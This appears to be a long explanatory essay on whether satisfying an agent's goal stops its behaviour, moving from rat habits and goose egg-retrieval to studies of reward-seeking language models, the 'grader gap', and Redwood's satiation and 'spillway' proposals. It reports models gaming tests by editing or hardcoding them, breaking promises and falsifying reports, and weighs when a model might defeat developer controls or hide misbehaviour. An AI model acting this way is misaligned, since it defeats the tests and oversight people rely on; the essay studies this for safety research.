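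An animal can choose quickly and simply using stored values, but predicting outcomes lets it use what it has learned more flexibly. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. This would explain why practised behaviour tends to become habitual, since stored values become more reliable with experience. Experiments on brain damage fit the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn normally but never seem to form habits, while damage to certain other regions makes even briefly trained rats behave habitually.

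A model-free learner may still pass a satisfaction test. A robot that practised in rooms where the cup was sometimes already on the table could have stored a low value for fetching a cup in that situation. It would then stop when its camera showed a cup on the table, without predicting anything. But it might ignore a person who said the cup was there if nobody had told it so during training.

An agent that engineers call model-free may have more than habits. A commenter on the blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* points out that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, two powerful model-free agents that play video games, still seem fairly goal-directed. Researchers decoded plans from the activity of the Sokoban network, which was also model-free. The computations an agent has learned matter more than whether its designers gave it a component for making predictions.

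### Why habits in people are hard to find

The results with rats led researchers to expect that long practice would produce habits in people. One study in 2009 found that it did, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits experimentally, and other groups also failed. People do seem to have habits in everyday life, so the experiments may have been too short or too artificial to create them.

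*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success in inducing habits, using a game that people played on their phones. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who had practised and earned more, were more likely to remain goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also found that, contrary to the usual view, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, while model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed behaviour nor habit. The link between stored values and habits is therefore less certain in people than the two-action table suggests.

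Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits. If participants still like the reward, they have a good reason to keep working for it. Satisfaction tests have the same weakness, since an agent that keeps working after someone tells it that it has succeeded may not believe them.

### Giving a language model a new belief

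Unlike a pigeon, a language model can be told things directly, but it may not believe them. The closest equivalent of these animal experiments for language models comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models act on their beliefs about what earns reward from their *grader*, the automatic process that scores their work. The paper calls this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, since a model that always skips difficult tests may do so out of habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker may also behave well for as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well.

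The simplest way to change a model's belief about the grader is to state the grader's preferences in the prompt. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, models sometimes recognised the prompt as a test and chose what they thought the tester wanted to see. Later versions of a model also followed instructions less reliably in general, so they may have looked less interested in the grader than they were. The researchers could therefore use prompts to detect reward-seeking, but not to show whether it was growing across versions.

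The main experiments therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, which puts the belief into the model's weights. It had four steps.

1. The researchers described, in several paragraphs, an imaginary world in which the claim was true.
2. A language model broke the description into separate facts.
3. The same language model expanded these facts into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
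4. The researchers trained the model under study to predict the next word in these documents, as in the first stage of ordinary training.

The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it. If they had, the model being tested might have copied the behaviour without using the belief.

There is fairly good evidence that the models absorbed the claims. When asked directly, they could usually state what the grader preferred. Højmark and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which models kept asserting implanted claims under hostile questioning, and the claims had internal representations close to those of real facts. They searched about 80,000 of their own samples for signs that a model suspected the information was planted, and found one such sample. However, a model could have had doubts that it never wrote down, and on some tasks the models rarely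 mentioned what they had learned.

### Why the experiment needed two opposing beliefs

Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. Suppose a model reads that its grader rewards comprehensions, and it starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like comprehensions too and be trying to please the users.

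In early trials, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and it wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different parties all changed their style by roughly the same amount, whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the size of the change whom a model was trying to please.

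Højmark and colleagues solved this by making the parties disagree. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the *grader gap* as

rate of comprehensions in the copy whose grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions in the copy whose grader prefers loops.

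If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 60%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. If a model simply tends to write comprehensions, both copies write them equally often and the gap is zero. The gap is negative if users influence the model more than the grader does. A gap of zero doesn't show that the grader has no influence, because the grader and the users might influence the model equally.

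The researchers repeated this with two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling. They also tested cases where the grader's preferred style conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with the fictional European law. None of the styles makes the code more correct, so a model has little reason to change style except to suit one of the parties.

### Checking the measure on models with known aims

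To check that the grader gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points over users. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and training had reduced that lean without fully reversing it, so the training may have failed rather than the measure.

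Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests that scored them. On the short tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. These results match the impression Redwood had already formed from watching the training, that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5.

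The documents never mentioned editing tests, and comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating. Training on one way of getting a high score therefore seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to the grader in general.

### How the gap changed during training

The researchers then measured four successive versions of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, saved during reinforcement learning for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap rose between the earliest and latest versions, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets but doubtful on others, and it comes from a single training run.

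Later versions also mentioned the implanted information more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap without any change in their goals. The gap still widened when Højmark and colleagues counted only the samples that recalled the information correctly, but this check is not very strong because it discarded nearly all the early version's samples on ten of the 14 sets.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To get permission to do a task, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

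| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing as it did before reading any documents, perhaps because it already believed this. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour greatly. In a second experiment, where the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, the late version again showed a much larger difference than the early one.

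### What the grader gap says about goals

These are route tests, because the documents change which behaviour the grader rewards rather than what the model wants. If the late version of o3 has the goal of scoring well, it can keep that goal while changing how it pursues it. The model's behaviour changes as we would expect if researchers had changed its beliefs and left its goal fairly steady. This supports one half of separability, that beliefs can change while goals stay fixed.

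Learning new facts did weaken the models' aims, though. In a separate test, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a particular party did what that party wanted in 67% to 72% of cases before reading the documents, and in 37% to 46% afterwards. Each version still favoured its own party about three times as often as either rival.

Aims also seem to have affected what models reported as fact. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership almost always remembered the leadership's preference, but it correctly stated the European law's preference only 27% of the time. Højmark and colleagues then examined new answers to the question about the law. In 18% of them, the model recalled both preferences correctly but gave the leadership's in order to please it. In 33%, it mixed the two up. A fresh copy trained only on the documents about the law got every answer right, and the researchers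 conclude that the original model had learned the belief but that its aim interfered with its answers. The fresh copy's result shows that the documents can teach the belief, but not that the original model held it after training on both sets of documents. The mixed-up answers suggest that it often didn't have a clear belief.

These experiments didn't change how much a model wanted a high score or lead it to believe that it already had one. In every condition, the grader had not yet judged the work. The experiments therefore don't show whether the late version of o3 would stop matching its code to the grader's preferences once it was sure of full marks.

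The second outcome is quite possible, because a model can have a large grader gap without wanting a high score at all. It might follow a rule such as "write code the way the grader likes it" without expecting anything in return, as a person might follow a house style. Its behaviour would still change with its beliefs about the grader, but full marks would give it no reason to stop. Alternatively, it might seek the grader's approval only to avoid further training that would change its other goals. Full marks would then matter only if the model also believed they protected it from retraining. Telling a model that its score is guaranteed could help separate these cases, because the grader's preferences stay the same and only what the model still has to gain by following them changes.

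## Telling a language model that its goal is already met

Guaranteeing a model full marks might improve its behaviour as well as reveal its goals. In 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research proposed that developers identify a model's unintended goals and satisfy the easy ones, as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control. His main example is a model whose goal is a high mark from a grader, whether or not the mark changes the weights that people later use. Developers can satisfy that goal with almost no effort.

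Developers could instead punish cheating whenever they catch it. Mallen worries that repeated punishment may only make the model better at avoiding detection, and he illustrates this with a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

### Finding the right payment

Mallen compares the drive for a high score to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, though it isn't a moral motive and almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls the food, but it is much less inclined to help if the trainer can't see what it is doing or someone has spilled food nearby. A model that wants a high score is in a similar position when people can't check its work properly, because work that only looks good may score just as well.

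A score that never changes the deployed model can affect it only if the model believes in the score, whereas food also acts on the body. Satiating a drive for score therefore has to work by cancellation.

Developers would have to give up a lot to satisfy some unintended preferences. A model might want to disable monitoring, influence the weights that developers deploy, or get high scores only as a means to long-term power. Developers would give up little to satisfy other preferences, but these can be hard to test. If a model wants its weights stored permanently, developers can't honestly try out different offers, because they either store the weights or don't.

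For preferences that a single task can satisfy, Mallen suggests finding the right payment by offering the model real choices:

1. The developers pick an ordinary task and a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for a model that they catch misbehaving.
2. They look for a payment *S* that the model values about as much as a gamble with, say, a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome.
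3. They repeat this for other kinds of task, then pay *S* throughout deployment while the model appears to cooperate. They may add a small bonus for good work.

Suppose the best cheap outcome is worth 1 to the model and the neutral outcome is worth 0. The payment *S* is then worth *U* = 0.99. Let *t* be the model's confidence that the developers will really pay, and *q* its estimate of its chance of taking what it wants by defeating their controls. Cooperating is worth *U* × *t*, and rebelling is worth *q*, since a failed attempt earns nothing. The model should therefore cooperate as long as

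*q* < *U* × *t*.

If *t* is 0.9, rebelling is worthwhile for the model only if its chance of success is above 89.1%. If *t* is 0.5, that threshold falls to 49.5%. A more generous payment hardly helps then, because raising *U* to 0.999 only moves the threshold to 49.95%. The developers would do better to work on getting the model to believe them.

The inequality uses the model's own estimate of its chances, which may be too high. Mallen points out that current models often attempt tasks too ambitious for them. He also warns that a model may treat a gamble set up by developers differently from doubt about its own abilities, in which case its earlier choices would be a poor guide.

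Since the reward depends on not getting caught, the drive never becomes completely inactive. Like the robot that sees a cat approaching its cup, the model has little to gain but something to protect. Mallen counts this as an advantage because it gives the model a reason to act safely, but it also gives the model a reason to hide anything that developers might regard as misbehaviour.

### Less effort and worse motives

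A satisfied model might not try as hard. Perhaps a desire for reward keeps it working after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. Without that desire, it might act on a preference for finishing quickly. According to Mallen, the people who commented on his drafts disagreed about this more than anything else. Some saw no reason the model would become less useful, and others thought it would almost certainly lose too much usefulness for the proposal to work.

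Mallen thinks a little extra training could restore the model's effort, but it might also make the model harder to satisfy, much as people get used to a higher salary. A bonus for good work would keep the model working but also give it a reason to cheat. He would drop the bonus if the model's other motives were good enough to get the work done.

Something like this loss of effort occurs in much simpler agents. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), small agents received an extra reward, up to a strict limit, for relieving an internal need. In both tasks, the agents ended with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the best policy at every setting tested. However, these agents could relieve the need themselves, and they returned to the task when doing so carried a modest penalty. The result is less relevant if only a developer can satisfy the need.

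Satisfying a harmless drive could also give more influence to a dangerous one. Mallen imagines a model in which 90% of the motivation takes little to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and misaligned. Once developers have satisfied the 90%, the ambitious part supplies nearly all of the model's reasons for acting, though the model would still lose what developers give it if it got caught. To be confident in satiation, developers would need evidence that almost none of the model's unintended preferences are ambitious, which is much harder than finding one preference that takes little to satisfy.

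They would also need to know which of the model's preferences are easy to satisfy, and asking it may not help. Mallen gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, a draft of his proposal and a question about the Stamp Act. He then offered it a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90% chance of getting whatever easily provided thing it wanted most. In one conversation Claude chose the donation but explained that this seemed helpful and did not reflect any deeper preference. In another it denied having such preferences and declined to choose. A summary of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", which made Mallen suspect that Claude regarded such preferences as unwelcome.

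Two conversations are weak evidence. In the one where Claude made a choice, Mallen had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble. Claude had also just read why he was asking, and a casual history question has no score to pursue. A model could have given the same answers whether or not it had a strong drive for score in coding tasks.

### A drive designed to be satisfied

Developers could avoid this guesswork by training in a desire that they already know how to satisfy. In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026), Anders Woodruff, with help from Mallen, suggests using a drive to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe. A spillway is a channel that lets excess water past a dam without damaging it. Faulty tests will reward some cheating during reinforcement learning,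 and Woodruff hopes this will strengthen the drive for score rather than something more dangerous, such as a desire for power. After training, the developers tell the model that its score will be 1, the maximum, whatever it does. The model can then stop cheating and do what the user wants.

In this proposal, the score is the result that a scoring function chosen by the developers would give to the model's work, not a number stored on a computer. During training, that function calculates the reward. In deployment, the developers choose a function that gives everything a 1, so their guarantee of the score is true.

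Woodruff compares the model to a student who takes pride in work that meets the teacher's criteria, even if the teacher records the wrong grade. The comparison explains how someone can care about a score that nobody has written down, but it also suggests a problem. Such a student would probably not be satisfied if the teacher announced that everyone would get an A, because the student wants to do work that deserves an A by a real standard. If training gave a model a desire like that, a guaranteed 1 would not satisfy it, just as spoiled milk would not satisfy Millie, who wanted milk but not just any milk.

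The proposal works only if one goal explains most of the model's cheating. Woodruff thinks the cheating that arises naturally in training is likely to be reflexive, which is a reason to install the drive for score before reinforcement learning begins.

The model also has to believe the guarantee. To support this, Woodruff's draft prompt for deployed models lets the model read the scoring function and see that it always gives the maximum score. But the same prompt makes that score conditional, "as long as you faithfully attempt to complete the tasks", and a careful reader could notice the contradiction.

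Some models act on information about scoring in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained apparently stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4 to please the grader. Deeper changes of belief may be harder. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model then defended this view even under hostile questioning.

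Jose and Stastny went on to reward the model for cheating on coding problems. Models that learn to cheat often behave worse in unrelated ways, and these would, for example, frame a colleague in a simulated office. If the documents had changed what cheating meant to the model, they should have prevented this. Instead, the models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without them.

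Other documents, which linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, did change the model's ethical answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. A spillway motivation needs both, because cheating has to become associated with the drive for score and its existing association with worse motives has to weaken.

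Even a satisfied model with the right beliefs needs some other motive to act. The drive for score could motivate every rewarded action by itself, so training might strengthen it until the model had few other motives. Woodruff also worries that the model might learn to use its new skills only for score and be unable to use them once satisfied.

### The first experiment

Arjun Khandelwal and colleagues reported the first test of the idea in May 2026, in *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B in three stages.

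1. They used synthetic document finetuning to teach the model about PRISM-4, a fictional AI system with a "score-drive" that stops influencing its behaviour once it is satisfied. These documents contained 5.2 million *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The researchers mixed in 14.4 million tokens of ordinary web text and 139,000 about two ways of cheating on coding tests.
2. They gave the model a *warm-start*, a short round of training on example answers to 200 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4 and was "unsatiated". In the answers, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written, the model wanted a score of 1 and cheated to get it.
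3. They used reinforcement learning on 93 harder problems. One test for each problem expected an answer that was off by one, so a correct program earned nothing. The prompt still told the model that it was unsatiated.

The model could see all the tests, so it could get full marks by *hardcoding*, which means writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. For example, if the task is to find a number's smallest prime divisor and the only test uses 10, a program that always returns 2 will pass.

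Khandelwal and colleagues then tested the model on ten problems kept out of training. This time they told it that it was satiated and its score was guaranteed. It cheated about 10% of the time.

They compared this method with inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in 2025. *Inoculation prompting* (2025), a post announcing both papers, describes it as asking for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to do it without being asked. A general inoculation prompt tells the model to cheat without explaining how, and may add that this helps developers find weaknesses. A specific one tells the model to hardcode the answers.

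| Training before the test | Cheating in the test |
|---|---|
| Documents, warm-start and reinforcement learning | About 10% |
| Documents and reinforcement learning, no warm-start | About 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with the best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Reinforcement learning with a specific inoculation prompt | About 0% |

These results don't show that a guaranteed score works better than a general inoculation prompt, because the spillway model had two extra stages of training, while the inoculated models went straight into reinforcement learning. The warm-start also exposed the spillway model to the kind of cheating that reinforcement learning would later reward. In that respect it resembles the specific inoculation prompt, which did better. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that developers who know which kind of cheating to expect can often detect it and refuse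 to reward it.

The numbers are also rough. The test had only ten problems, so one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the results. The researchers ran each method only a couple of times, and in one run with a general inoculation prompt, cheating in the test fell to zero for reasons they couldn't explain. The large gap between the runs with and without the warm-start is less likely to be due to chance. Without the warm-start, the model cheated as much in the test as in training, so reading about PRISM-4 wasn't enough for a guaranteed score to reduce cheating.

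### A belief or a switch

The 10% result has at least two explanations. The model may have had the goal of getting a high score, believed that it already had one, and so had no reason to cheat. Or it may have learned to cheat when its prompt contained the wording about being unsatiated, and behaved normally when that wording was missing. The second explanation doesn't require the model to have a satisfied goal or any belief about its score.

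The cheating rates before reinforcement learning make the switch more plausible. After the warm-start, the model already cheated about 40% of the time when the prompt said it was unsatiated and about 0% when the prompt said it was satiated. Reinforcement learning raised these rates to about 100% and 10%, preserving most of the existing contrast. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the warm-start may help partly because it leaves less cheating for reinforcement learning to teach, although some of their 95 runs don't fit this pattern.

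The 0% doesn't need much explanation. Llama 3.3 70B didn't learn to cheat on these problems even after many steps of training with an ordinary prompt. The warm-start taught it to cheat under one particular prompt, and it may have continued not to cheat under a different one.

None of the 200 warm-start examples showed a satiated model working honestly, but in at least one the model said what it would do if satiated. In that sample, which Khandelwal and colleagues published, the tests require a program to find both seven and eight consonants in the same phrase. The model decides to hardcode the answers and remarks that it would have written a correct program if its score-drive had been satiated. A model could learn from this how PRISM-4 is supposed to behave, and then behave that way without wanting a score. The lack of examples of honest work by a satiated model therefore supports the first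 explanation less than it seems to, because the model may not have had to work out for itself what being satiated implied.

The strongest evidence that the model didn't learn the intended goal comes from easier problems with correct tests. The unsatiated model still cheated on these, even though an honest program would have earned full marks. A model that wanted only a high score might have been indifferent between the two methods, but the researchers had tried to create one that also wanted to help and cheated only when honest work wouldn't score. They attribute the failure to the warm-start, in which an unsatiated model always cheated. The model seems to have learned to treat being unsatiated as something close to an instruction to cheat.

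Other experiments have produced a similar contrast without telling the model that its goal was already met. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models with an extra sentence in the prompt saying that the test would pass perfectly if they made no errors. Both models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training. Removing the sentence almost eliminated the cheating.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a model trained with a fixed, arbitrary prompt may show what it has learned only when that prompt is present. In one experiment, they taught models habits such as answering in French with an irrelevant sentence in the training prompt, and removing that sentence was enough to suppress the habits. In another, irrelevant prompts made the learned habits more general. The prompt could therefore have acted as a switch in the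 PRISM-4 experiment, but we can't assume that any change to the prompt would have reduced cheating by the same amount.

### Controls that could decide the question

Readers of the experiment suggested several controls. One was to leave out PRISM-4 and train the model with an unrelated phrase in the prompt, then test it with a different unrelated phrase. If cheating still fell from 100% to 10%, the guarantee would have added nothing. Another reader wanted the training and test prompts to differ by only a few words, such as by replacing "unsatiated" with "satiated". This would rule out the possibility that the model was reacting to a prompt that was unfamiliar overall, but the model could still have learned to change its behavior in response to a single word. The same reader suggested giving the warm-start to a model that hadn't read the documents, to find out whether the documents had any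 effect.

It would also help to reword the guarantee, for example as "you already have full marks for this problem, whatever you hand in". Success would not be decisive, though, because if the wording about being unsatiated causes the cheating, any prompt without it might lead to honest work.

A better test would leave the training prompt unchanged and give the model indirect evidence about its score elsewhere. The experimenters could include among the task's files a scoring program that plainly gives every answer a 1. A model that wants a score should work out that it has nothing to gain by cheating, whereas a model that is responding to the prompt's wording should keep cheating. For comparison, the experimenters could include a program that gives a 1 to every answer on some other task. They could also reverse the test by telling the model that it is satiated while including a scoring program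 that clearly rewards only answers that pass the tests.

Partial guarantees would provide a finer test. Suppose that the model is certain to score at least *g*, that cheating will bring the score up to 1, and that honest work will leave it at *g*. If *w* is how much the model wants a full point and *h* is how much it prefers honest work, it should cheat only when

(1 − *g*)*w* > *h*.

With *w* = 1 and *h* = 0.05, the model should cheat if the guaranteed minimum is 0.9, because it can still gain 0.1, but not if the minimum is 0.99. Since *h* probably varies between problems, the overall rate of cheating should fall gradually as the minimum rises. A model that had only learned to react to the words "satiated" and "unsatiated" should not show this pattern.

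These tests are of little use unless the model wants a high score. The experimenters could check this by telling an unsatiated model that the scorer detects hardcoded solutions and gives them a 0. If the model believed this and still hardcoded, we would have no reason to think it has a goal that a guarantee could satisfy.

Experimenters could also teach the model about the guarantee through invented documents instead of the prompt, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders' preferences. However, the model can learn the wrong thing from such documents. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developers would make it unlearn abilities if it scored too well. The model sometimes concluded that they had already done so, and performed badly because it thought it wasn't clever enough to do better. The paper also suggests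 writing the belief into the start of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there, which takes less work but is effective only if the model's written reasoning guides what it does.

Different training might make a model more likely to really respond to the guarantee. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes giving a model descriptions of how its work will be evaluated, and reports two small experiments intended to show that such descriptions can steer behaviour. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest adapting this idea by varying the scoring rule between training problems, so that the model has to read the description to know what will score well. In their own experiment, the unsatiated model could always get full marks by hardcoding, so it never needed to learn what the score depended on.

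No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with these controls since May 2026, so it is still unclear whether a model has ever stopped cheating because it believed it already had the score it wanted.

A switch might be enough for a developer who only wants less cheating. In a reply to a reader, Woodruff says the aim is to keep the motive for reward hacking separate from the helpful motives and not activate it in deployment. Woodruff also suggests that inoculation prompting might achieve something similar. But a switch is reliable only if nothing in deployment resembles the wording that turns it on. A model with a real goal could instead start cheating again under the same prompt if it came to doubt the guarantee.

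## How a satisfied goal can go on driving action

A model that goes back to cheating because it doubts its guaranteed score is acting sensibly on its beliefs, as the broom does when it checks the cauldron once more. But doubt does not explain every agent that keeps working on a finished job. A robot might be certain that the cup is already on the table and still reach for it. Its arm may be finishing a movement that never depended on where the cup was, or training may have given it the goal of handling cups for its own sake. Better evidence that the cup is in place would stop a robot that was in doubt, but it would have no effect in either of these cases.

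### Actions that only need a cue

In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen studied how greylag geese recover eggs that have rolled out of the nest. The goose reaches over the egg, puts the underside of her bill behind it and pulls it back, with small sideways movements that keep it from rolling off. If someone takes the egg away after she has started, the sideways movements stop, but she goes on pulling her bill back to the nest.

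Contact with the egg seems to control the goose's sideways movements, whereas the pull towards the nest needs the egg only to get started. No egg reaches the nest in the experiment, so the goose's goal isn't satisfied. But since the pull continues after the egg has gone, it would probably also continue if someone had already put the egg back. The goose resembles the programmed agent that finishes its plan after someone else has done the job.

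The story of the digger wasp is a closer example of a satisfied goal that still drives action. In the nineteenth century, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp bring a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow and go in to inspect the burrow before dragging the cricket inside. While she was below, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She brought it back to the entrance and then inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported repeating this about forty times with the same result.

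Philosophers and computer scientists have often retold this as proof that an animal that looks clever can be following a blind routine. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer pointed out that the retellings leave out Fabre's observation that wasps from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Looking again may also be useful, since something could have entered the burrow while the wasp was fetching the cricket. Repetition alone therefore doesn't show that a cue is producing the action without any goal.

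Some reward hacking may be a reflex of this sort, as Woodruff suspects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a varied set of coding tasks with scoring that a model could cheat. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated on new tasks with a different structure. That counts against a very narrow reflex, such as editing one familiar kind of test file. According to the paper, the results would fit models that seek apparent success, but would equally fit models whose cheating extends only to tasks fairly similar to those in training. A broad cue, such as the presence of any automatic test, could trigger cheating in many settings even if the model has no goal about its score.

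Experimenters could vary the cue and the reward separately. If the familiar tests are present but cheating is no longer rewarded, a reflex to cheat should persist for a while, as a rat's habit does after the rat stops wanting the food. If the tests look unfamiliar but cheating is still rewarded, a model with a goal should try new ways to cheat, while a reflex should not appear.

### Means that have become ends

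*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a policy that collected useless keys, although it was rewarded for opening chests. It was trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to pick up every key before opening the last chest.

The training scores did not prevent this because, when keys are scarce, an agent that wants keys for their own sake will still score well as long as it also visits some chests. Suppose a maze has five keys and ten chests, and each chest uses up a key. An agent can earn at most five, and only by picking up every key. If the maze has ten keys and five chests, collecting the last five keys takes time and earns the agent nothing.

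*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses one type of maze with 3 keys and 10 chests and another with 10 keys and 3 chests. In most mazes with few keys, an agent that valued keys as well as chests would collect keys slightly earlier than was best, which would hardly affect its score. In most mazes with many keys, it would make long detours for keys and open its chests late. Training almost entirely on mazes with few keys therefore does very little to favor one goal over the other.

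If the agent's goal is to have as many keys as possible, the goal remains unsatisfied as long as there is a key left to collect, so cancellation has not failed when the agent keeps collecting. An observer would think the agent already had enough keys only by assuming that they are for opening chests. Convincing the agent that it has a key for every chest would not make it stop.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar agent that gathers apples in a world with monsters. It can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. Agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps learned to value shields. In 200-step episodes, they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained at that length, presumably because monsters became scarce and the shields were no longer useful. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered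 situations with no monsters left and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. Training an agent in some situations where a means is useless may therefore be enough to stop that means from becoming an end.

The policy's goal in the key experiment may not have been to have keys, either. The game shows the player's keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the policy occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. An agent that wanted to possess keys and understood the display would have known that it already had them, whereas a policy drawn to anything that looks like a key would behave this way. The policy may also have wanted to possess keys and misread the display, so the behavior favors the explanation that it was drawn to the look of keys but isn't conclusive. The same question arises for the language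 model that picked up a useless key on its way across a grid, although it had been told about the keys in text.

An agent that has come to value keys for their own sake should try to get them in unfamiliar ways. It might learn to press a button that delivers keys from out of sight, whereas an agent that only reacts to the sight of a key would have no reason to press it. The first agent should also stop looking for keys once it is given every key in the maze.

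### Knowing that it is done without stopping

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may go back to a locked door again and again while agreeing that they have locked it. To explain this, Henry Szechtman and Erik Woody suggested in 2004 that people have a motivational system for guarding against possible dangers, such as intruders and infection. The body signals when someone has eaten enough, but nothing signals that a danger has gone if it never appeared. On their account, taking a precaution normally produces a feeling of having done enough, which switches the system off. In people who check compulsively, this feeling is too weak or absent, so they keep checking even though they believe the door is locked.

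If they are right, the disorder is a problem with stopping rather than starting. In a 2012 experiment, their research group had people put a hand into wet nappies and then wash for 30 seconds. People with washing compulsions did not have a clearly stronger bodily reaction to the nappies than other people, but their reaction subsided less after washing. That fits the theory well, although washing may differ from checking, where the worry is about something the person can't feel on their skin.

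Soon after the theory appeared, several psychologists objected that it does not account for the variety of symptoms in the disorder. A rival explanation attributes repeated checking to doubt. In 2003 Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt asked healthy students to turn off and check a gas stove on a computer screen again and again. The students remembered the last check about as accurately as students who had been checking something else, but their memories were less vivid and they had less confidence in them. Checking to remove doubt may therefore create more of it. On this explanation, the person's belief that the door is locked is weaker than it sounds, and they go back because they are uncertain.

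A bet could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a burglary would cost someone £10,000. If they think there is one chance in a thousand that the door is unlocked, a check that removed this risk would be worth £10 to them, so a quick look is sensible. If they would bet at a million to one that the door is locked, the same check is worth a penny. Doubt does not explain why someone who would take that bet still spends an hour at the door. This calculation assumes that £10,000 is all they have at stake, but psychologists who study beliefs in this disorder argue that many patients feel an exaggerated responsibility for preventing harm. In a 1995 experiment, patients felt less urge to check when someone else took responsibility for the outcome. Szechtman and Woody could accept this result, though, because having less responsibility might also keep the alarm from starting.

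An artificial agent would have the same fault if it represented the job as done but this did not affect its choice of actions. The household model that kept walking around after switching on the lamp might have had this fault, if it represented the lamp as on. Reasoning models also sometimes fail to stop reasoning. *HarnessBank* (2026) studied an agent's *harness*, the program that gives a language model its prompts and runs its tools. In four of the six kinds of task it examined, the most common failure was that the model kept reasoning until its budget ran out and returned an empty reply. On a set of programming problems, switching off reasoning after such a failure helped more than allowing the model 16 times as many tokens.

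These models often seem to have had what they needed to answer, and giving them more room to think was not the solution. But the result doesn't establish that they believed they had finished. To test that, an experimenter could interrupt the reasoning at several points and ask the model for an answer and how much it would bet that the answer is right. If the answers were correct and the bets high long before the budget ran out, the model would have failed to stop in the sense that Szechtman and Woody describe.

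### A limit that does not last

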